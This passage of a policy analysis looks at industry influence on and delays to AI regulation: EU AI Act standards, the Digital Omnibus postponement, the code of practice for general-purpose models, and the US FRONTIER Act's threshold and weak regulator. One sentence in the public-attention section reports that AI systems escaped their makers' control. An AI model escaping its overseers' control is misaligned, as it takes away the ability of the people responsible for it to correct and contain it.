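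The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it told the Ombudsman about a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both statements could be true if the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. Reclassifying the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would cut industry's share from 55% to 38%. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that only participants can use, so outsiders can't check how it classified people or how many answered.

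Industry's share of the members may be a poor measure of its influence. National delegations cast the votes, and the four groups that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment cannot vote. Only two of the 89 members of Britain's national committee came from civil society. A multinational can also join several national committees at once. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make the same point and then realizing that "they all have the same line manager". An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the text.

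Some evidence points the other way. Small Business Standards, one of the four funded groups, leads the working group on risk and quality management. EU grants cover most of the four groups' costs. These grants, which are for all the groups' work on standards, ranged from an average of €366,000 a year for the trade unions to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards.

The Commission's main defense is that writing technical standards takes people who understand the technology, many of whom work for companies. Its own advisory groups require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 did the same, companies that make AI systems could not take part.

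Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make a broader case for private standards. They argue that critics should compare standards bodies with real governments, which are often slow and short of expertise, instead of with an ideal regulator. JTC 21, however, has not been fast either. Mueller and Yoo accept that industry may capture a standards body but think that good institutional design can manage the risk. Their argument is mostly about voluntary standards that compete for users, but a European harmonised standard has less competition because it comes with a legal advantage.

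The need for expertise justifies having company engineers on the committee, but it doesn't explain why the public can't find out which companies they work for. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman investigated the Commission's oversight of the standard-setting process. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), dated 25 November, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Still, the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

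Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's role in setting standards could dilute the limits on AI agents. They may be right, but dilution is almost impossible for outsiders to measure because the minutes and working drafts are confidential. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a "public enquiry", but they can't see what an earlier version required or who had it changed.

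### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies signed a letter asking the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act (Caroli and Uuk, 2025, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*). The Commission responded to such demands by saying it would not delay the Act at that time (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Four months later it proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that included a delay.

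The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026), about five weeks before the first high-risk duties would otherwise have started.

| Duty | Original start | New start |
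|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

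According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Omnibus cites the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk dates. The briefing also mentions problems in setting up national authorities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, the Council of the EU called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union", a motive that would have existed even if every standard had been ready.

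It is hard to know whether the EU would have postponed the duties if the standards had been ready. Companies could fairly complain that they couldn't easily prepare without them. But the Act didn't make its duties conditional on the standards, and the Commission could have started work on common specifications in 2025. The lack of standards probably made the postponement much easier to defend, and it may have helped persuade some legislators who would have rejected an argument about competitiveness alone.

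The Commission had first proposed to link the dates to the standards. The high-risk duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. A company that disliked the duties would have gained from slowing the standards committee. Legislators kept only the latest dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, unless companies win another extension.

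Banks welcomed the delay, although from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they bought time without fixing the law.

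The delay could have permanent effects because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 might never have to meet requirements that would have applied to it under the original timetable. Similarly, the SEC's late clawback rule did not cover earlier bonuses.

### How the code for general-purpose models changed

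The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It relies instead on a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code is voluntary and adds no legal obligations. The code also doesn't give developers the formal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

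The code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late. Caroli and Uuk blame the delay partly on criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. But the code still came out before the duties for general-purpose models began, as scheduled, on 2 August.

Independent experts chaired the four working groups that wrote the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Outsiders can therefore trace changes that would be hidden in a standards committee. The table tracks three commitments. The first two apply only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

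| Commitment | 2024 drafts | March 2025 draft | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk | On the main list of risks | Moved to a list of risks to consider | Not on the main list, but developers must look for risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside evaluation before release | Expected, in general terms | Required, with exceptions | Required for model evaluations, with exceptions |
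| Check copyright in datasets obtained from others | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to get information | Dropped |

The change to the list of systemic risks drew the loudest protest. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in March 2025 that developers could now treat threats to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. The final code partly met this objection. Every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk must assess four risks (cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). It must also search for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

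Industry groups had wanted the code to require no more than the Act did, but the public record doesn't tie the removal of discrimination to a particular company. The change can also be defended as a correction. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants just as easily.

Google publicly criticized the requirement for outside evaluation in February 2025, but the March draft made it more definite and the final code kept it. Under the final code, a developer can skip the evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

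The copyright check is the clearest case of dilution. Technology companies wanted lighter copyright duties, publishers and artists wanted heavier ones, and the final text moved closer to the companies' position.

Developers had better access to the people writing the code than most participants did, including dedicated workshops with the chairs, according to *Bias baked in*. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies further privileged access near the end of the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper by Meta on the second draft. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper from the German parliament's register, warned that the code risked making "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".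 Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. These documents prove that companies and their allies applied pressure, but they can't show which edits the pressure caused.

Industry didn't get everything it wanted. On the day the final code was published, the technology trade association CCIA Europe complained in a statement, *AI Act* (2025), that the code still imposed "a disproportionate burden".

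More than twenty companies had nevertheless signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Non-signatories must still comply with the Act, but they have to show compliance in some other way. A developer can bargain over a voluntary code by threatening not to sign it, but that threat would not work against a binding American rule.

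### What would apply in the United States

If the FRONTIER Act passed and the agency's rules were late, Congress could face the same choice EU legislators faced in 2026. Developers could argue that the duty to publish a safety framework should wait for the rules too, despite its fixed start date. That argument would sound reasonable, and a similar one helped postpone the EU's high-risk duties. Colorado's legislature also postponed its AI act before replacing it.

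The code of practice suggests that publishing usable guidance before duties begin, even if it is voluntary, may help protect their start date. EU legislators kept the start date for the general-purpose model duties after the code appeared, but postponed the high-risk duties when the standards for them did not appear. This is only one comparison, and the code was easier to produce because it covered far fewer companies and products.

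Europe's experience is a much weaker guide to how far an American rule would be diluted, because the procedures differ. CEN and CENELEC take comments but don't have to publish a reasoned answer to each significant one. EU courts can interpret a harmonised standard, and national governments or the European Parliament can object to one after the Commission cites it. But a company or campaign group can't ask a court to strike down a standard because the committee ignored its evidence, as it could with an American rule. Companies therefore have more opportunities to delay a rule in court in the United States, and the public there can see more of what companies asked for.

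Some of that openness would disappear if the Under Secretary based the licensing rule on a private testing standard. The agency's choice of standard would still go through notice and comment, but the bargaining that produced the standard could be as hidden as it is in Europe.

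## How AI differs from finance and environmental regulation

Most of the evidence on how rules change under industry pressure comes from the regulation of banks, factories and chemical makers. It is a good guide to AI only if the regulator, the companies and the politics are similar. Some differences suggest an AI rule would hold up worse than the older rules did, and others suggest it would hold up better.

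### A very small regulator

The federal body with the most relevant expertise is a small center in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center has no power to write binding rules. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the new Under Secretary, who would probably rely on CAISSI's staff or compete with the center for the same experts.

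Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) notes. The table also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and the CFTC, which was the smaller of the two market regulators that wrote Dodd-Frank rules. The bureau's figure comes from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The last row is one-third of the $10 billion in AI spending over three years that makes a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

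| Organization | Yearly budget or spending |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, 2026 | up to $10 million |
| British counterpart | about $80 million |
| CFTC, 2010 | about $169 million |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2027 (proposed) | $414 million |
| Smallest "very large" developer | about $3.3 billion |

If a technical expert costs $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing. Even the smallest company that needed a verifier would spend more than 300 times the center's budget on AI.

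The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent institute took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

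Congress could fix part of this quickly. A House committee has approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year for the center through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed two amendments, one raising the sum to $100 million and the other removing a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

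The EPA and the financial regulators also depended on companies for data, but they had large permanent staffs to check it. An AI agency with a few dozen experts would be more exposed to the one-sided submissions that Wagner described, so its rules would probably be diluted more and delayed longer. On the other hand, university researchers can test an AI model once its developer has released it, whereas they usually can't measure emissions inside a company's factory. But they need the developer's permission to test unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous.

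The FRONTIER Act is meant to compensate by drawing on outside expertise. Private verifiers would do most of the assessments, and the Under Secretary would set up procedures for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking the verifiers' licenses. The House bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, but its clause on the panels has no such requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must do the assessments itself at first, because a market of private assessors doesn't exist yet. That seems right, but CAISSI could hardly do them on its present budget.

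### How companies influence AI policy

In an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems politicians take up and how politicians think about them. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned how companies manage information. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals and neglected others.

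These interviews record what well-placed people believed in 2024, before any agency had finished a binding federal rule for frontier developers. Later events support some items on the list. Direct pressure helped narrow California's rules, and developers had privileged access to the people writing the EU's code of practice. Tran and colleagues' study of citations gives less support to the idea that companies dominate public comments with technical evidence.

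Agenda-setting is now easy to observe, since ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has published its own blueprint for federal legislation. ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform rulemaking but doesn't want developers to write the rules. It accuses all three of retreating from or working around their own safety commitments in the past two years. A blueprint can influence a law well before an agency invites comments, so a study of the comments would miss its effect.

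### A divided industry

Banks disagreed about many details of Dodd-Frank, but no large bank seems to have campaigned for a stricter Volcker Rule. AI developers are more divided. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make frontier developers assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The law would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

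*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks had replied "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). In October he criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier, a threshold one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and he thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

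Sacks's charge is a version of Stigler's theory that companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. The charge is plausible because a large developer can afford evaluators more easily than a small one. But Carpenter and Moss would want evidence both that Anthropic might gain from the plan and that the plan moves policy away from the public interest. A power to block training would also restrict Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models.

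The industry's political money is also divided. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, although the company itself has lobbied for mandatory national requirements. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both figures predate most of the midterm campaign, so the final totals were probably higher.

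OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. These disclosures omit much of the work companies do on agency rules, as the banking figures showed. Even so, Meta's reported spending alone was more than twice CAISI's annual budget.

A split among AI developers could make an agency's job easier. Suppose one developer tells the Under Secretary that a test for dangerous capabilities would take six months, and a rival replies that it runs the same test in three weeks. The agency has learned something its own staff might never have discovered. David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found in *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012) that coalitions had more influence on federal rules when their members agreed. Amy McKay and Yackee found in *Interest Group Competition on Federal Agency Rules* (2007) that agencies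 tended to favor whichever side commented more, so support from some developers might at least make the comments less lopsided.

The benefit probably ends when a rule reaches court. A single company can sue, and its rivals' support for the rule doesn't fix a legal flaw in it. xAI sued over the California and Colorado laws without waiting for the rest of the industry.

When an industry is divided, a rule can also end up suiting only one part of it. In 1979 EPA required new coal-fired power stations to remove a large share of the sulfur from their emissions, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that eastern producers of high-sulfur coal had joined environmentalists in pressing for this approach. The rule took away much of the advantage of western producers, whose coal was cleaner, and made clean air more expensive than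 it needed to be.

An AI licensing rule could do something similar if its tests closely matched one developer's existing procedures. Fixed costs would also burden smaller developers more. If verification cost every company $50 million a year, it would take 0.2% of the AI budget of a developer spending $30 billion a year, but 1.5% for one spending $3.3 billion. The FRONTIER Act classes both as "very large", so its size thresholds protect small startups but not the smaller of these two developers.

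The split makes AI developers less likely than banks were to campaign together against any rule, but it also makes the rule's content harder to predict. A researcher looking for capture would need to check both whether the rule became weaker and whether it favored some developers over others.

### Public attention

The public is worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

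In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business does best when voters aren't paying attention. He compared rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and found that managers usually got what they wanted while the subject stayed obscure. Once voters care about an issue, politicians have a reason to learn about it and can no longer leave it to the companies. But most of his evidence concerns laws and corporate governance codes, not American agency rules.

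The evidence from agency rules is mixed on whether public attention limits business influence. One of Dwidar and Thomas's models and the history of the Tank Car Rule suggest that it does, but the debit card fee cap and California's privacy rules both moved in industry's direction despite heavy attention. Attention seems to help most when it brings in people who can argue about the details, but it can also bring in elected officials who agree with the companies.

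The difference from finance may also be smaller than the polls suggest. Americans were furious with banks in 2010, but most of them had probably stopped following the Volcker Rule long before regulators finished it in 2013. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction may likewise not follow the technical details of rulemaking, such as a proposed definition of "substantial modification".

AI may stay in the news longer because new incidents keep happening, and an incident can lead to a stricter rule, as the London Whale did. But the federal government first responded to such incidents in AI with a voluntary pact rather than a rule. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under the pact, ABC News reports, and his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them. House Speaker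 Mike Johnson likewise said that companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders.

Public attention probably makes it harder for an agency to abandon the first licensing rule. It does much less to protect the technical provisions, or later amendments that hardly anyone notices.

### Rules that go out of date

A late rule can still work if what it regulates has changed little. The toxic emissions that EPA regulated in 2004 harmed people in much the same way as they had in 1990. AI changes much faster. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year, which means developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of capability.

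If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, a slightly cautious reading of Ball's figure, it would fall by a factor of about 11 over the 634 days (about 1.7 years) in the ordinary timetable for a FRONTIER Act rule. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when the law passed would take about 9 × 10²⁴ when the agency issued its rule. After four years, roughly the average time in GAO's 2009 review, it would take less than 1/200 of the original amount.

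Delay could therefore weaken an AI rule even if its wording never changed. Rules that specify numbers or named tests are more vulnerable to this than broad principles, since a duty to achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation doesn't depend on how a developer trains its models. *Law Proofing the Future* concludes that legislatures should rarely write technology-specific rules, because general laws on fraud, negligence and other harms go out of date less easily. But courts usually apply those laws after somebody has been hurt, so the laws are a poor substitute for precautions against a catastrophe.

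### The 10²⁶ threshold

The FRONTIER Act's threshold already has this problem. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

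The way the bill counts computing doesn't solve the problem. Ball observed that many older thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after their initial training. The FRONTIER Act avoids that mistake by counting the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications as well as for the original training run. But according to backslashN (2026), in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that its figure also includes these later stages. The models in question would therefore still fall below the threshold.

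A developer might also be able to stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The bill counts computing spent on a model and on any earlier model that the developer modified, but it doesn't clearly count the computing used to train the larger model.

Suppose an older model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a newer one with the same dangerous capabilities took 6 × 10²⁵. The table shows how different thresholds would treat each model.

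| Threshold | Covers the older model | Covers the newer model | Could the Under Secretary choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Already in the bill |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

The agency can't adopt the only threshold here that covers both models. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. But it only lets the Under Secretary "increase" the thresholds, and the review it requires every two years is limited to whether an increase is warranted. An official who found convincing evidence that a threshold was too high could publish the evidence but couldn't lower the threshold.

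The bill's other powers wouldn't help much. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a model below the threshold can't legally pose one, however dangerous it is. The Secretary's emergency orders depend on the same definition. States might be unable to regulate these models either, because the preemption clause also protects developers of smaller models.

The gap is narrower than Kaplan's statement might suggest. A commenter in the forum thread pointed out that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, but its published framework would have to cover only its frontier models, so it could legally leave out models below that threshold. The largest new models will probably stay above the threshold, while a growing number of models with last year's most dangerous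 capabilities fall below it.

Congress could let the agency lower the threshold as well as raise it. Sacks objects, with some reason, that a lower threshold would catch startups. Keeping the FRONTIER Act's existing tests, which reserve the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues and AI budgets, would protect most small companies. Congress could also regulate developers instead of models, as Ball recommends, so that the duties of a company above a certain size would cover everything it trains.

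Using a direct measure of progress instead of computing would be harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Companies also rarely publish it, so an agency would depend on them for the figures.

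This weakness is in the bill as introduced, so no company had to lobby an agency for it. It may be an ordinary drafting mistake. But developers whose models fell below the threshold would have good reason to oppose lowering it, and Congress is slow to amend technical laws even when nobody objects.

### Presidential control

Presidents have often redirected financial and environmental rules, but AI regulation would be especially easy for them to control. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the FRONTIER Act's rules. Members of the SEC, by contrast, need Senate confirmation and serve fixed terms, which for decades gave them some protection from the White House. That protection has weakened. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) noted that the Supreme Court backed Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner in June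 2026. The FTC would write the rules under H.R. 8094.

The White House is already taking more control of CAISSI. In October it planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration will alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Separately, a task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relations with developers, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

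Presidential control sometimes works against companies. After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump kept federal regulation light for about a year. In early June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary process for vetting advanced models. Before the government put that process into effect, it used export controls to stop Anthropic from releasing its Mythos 5 and Fable models, and it later pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, described the result as "an almost complete moratorium on new releases".

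The White House imposed the June restrictions in weeks without asking for comments, whereas an agency would have needed months or years to do so through notice and comment. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that officials who find rulemaking too slow turn to informal methods that are less open and less accountable, and the June restrictions fit that description. They were also easy to reverse. The administration partly lifted its ban on one Anthropic model within the month, and by November Anthropic had released a newer version of Fable.

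The experience gave developers a reason to want formal rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process". Delaying rules is less attractive to a developer if the president might block its next model without explanation, and it may then prefer a demanding rule with published criteria and a right to sue. But companies were reluctant to press the White House for answers because they feared it might punish them with more export controls.

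A new AI bill would also have to survive a possible presidential veto, although members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027 have shown an appetite for strict AI regulation, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026). If a bill became law, the president would still control OIRA. A president who wanted a licensing rule could have OIRA finish each review in days, but one who disliked the rule could hold it there past the statutory deadline until somebody sued and won, even if every developer had asked for it.
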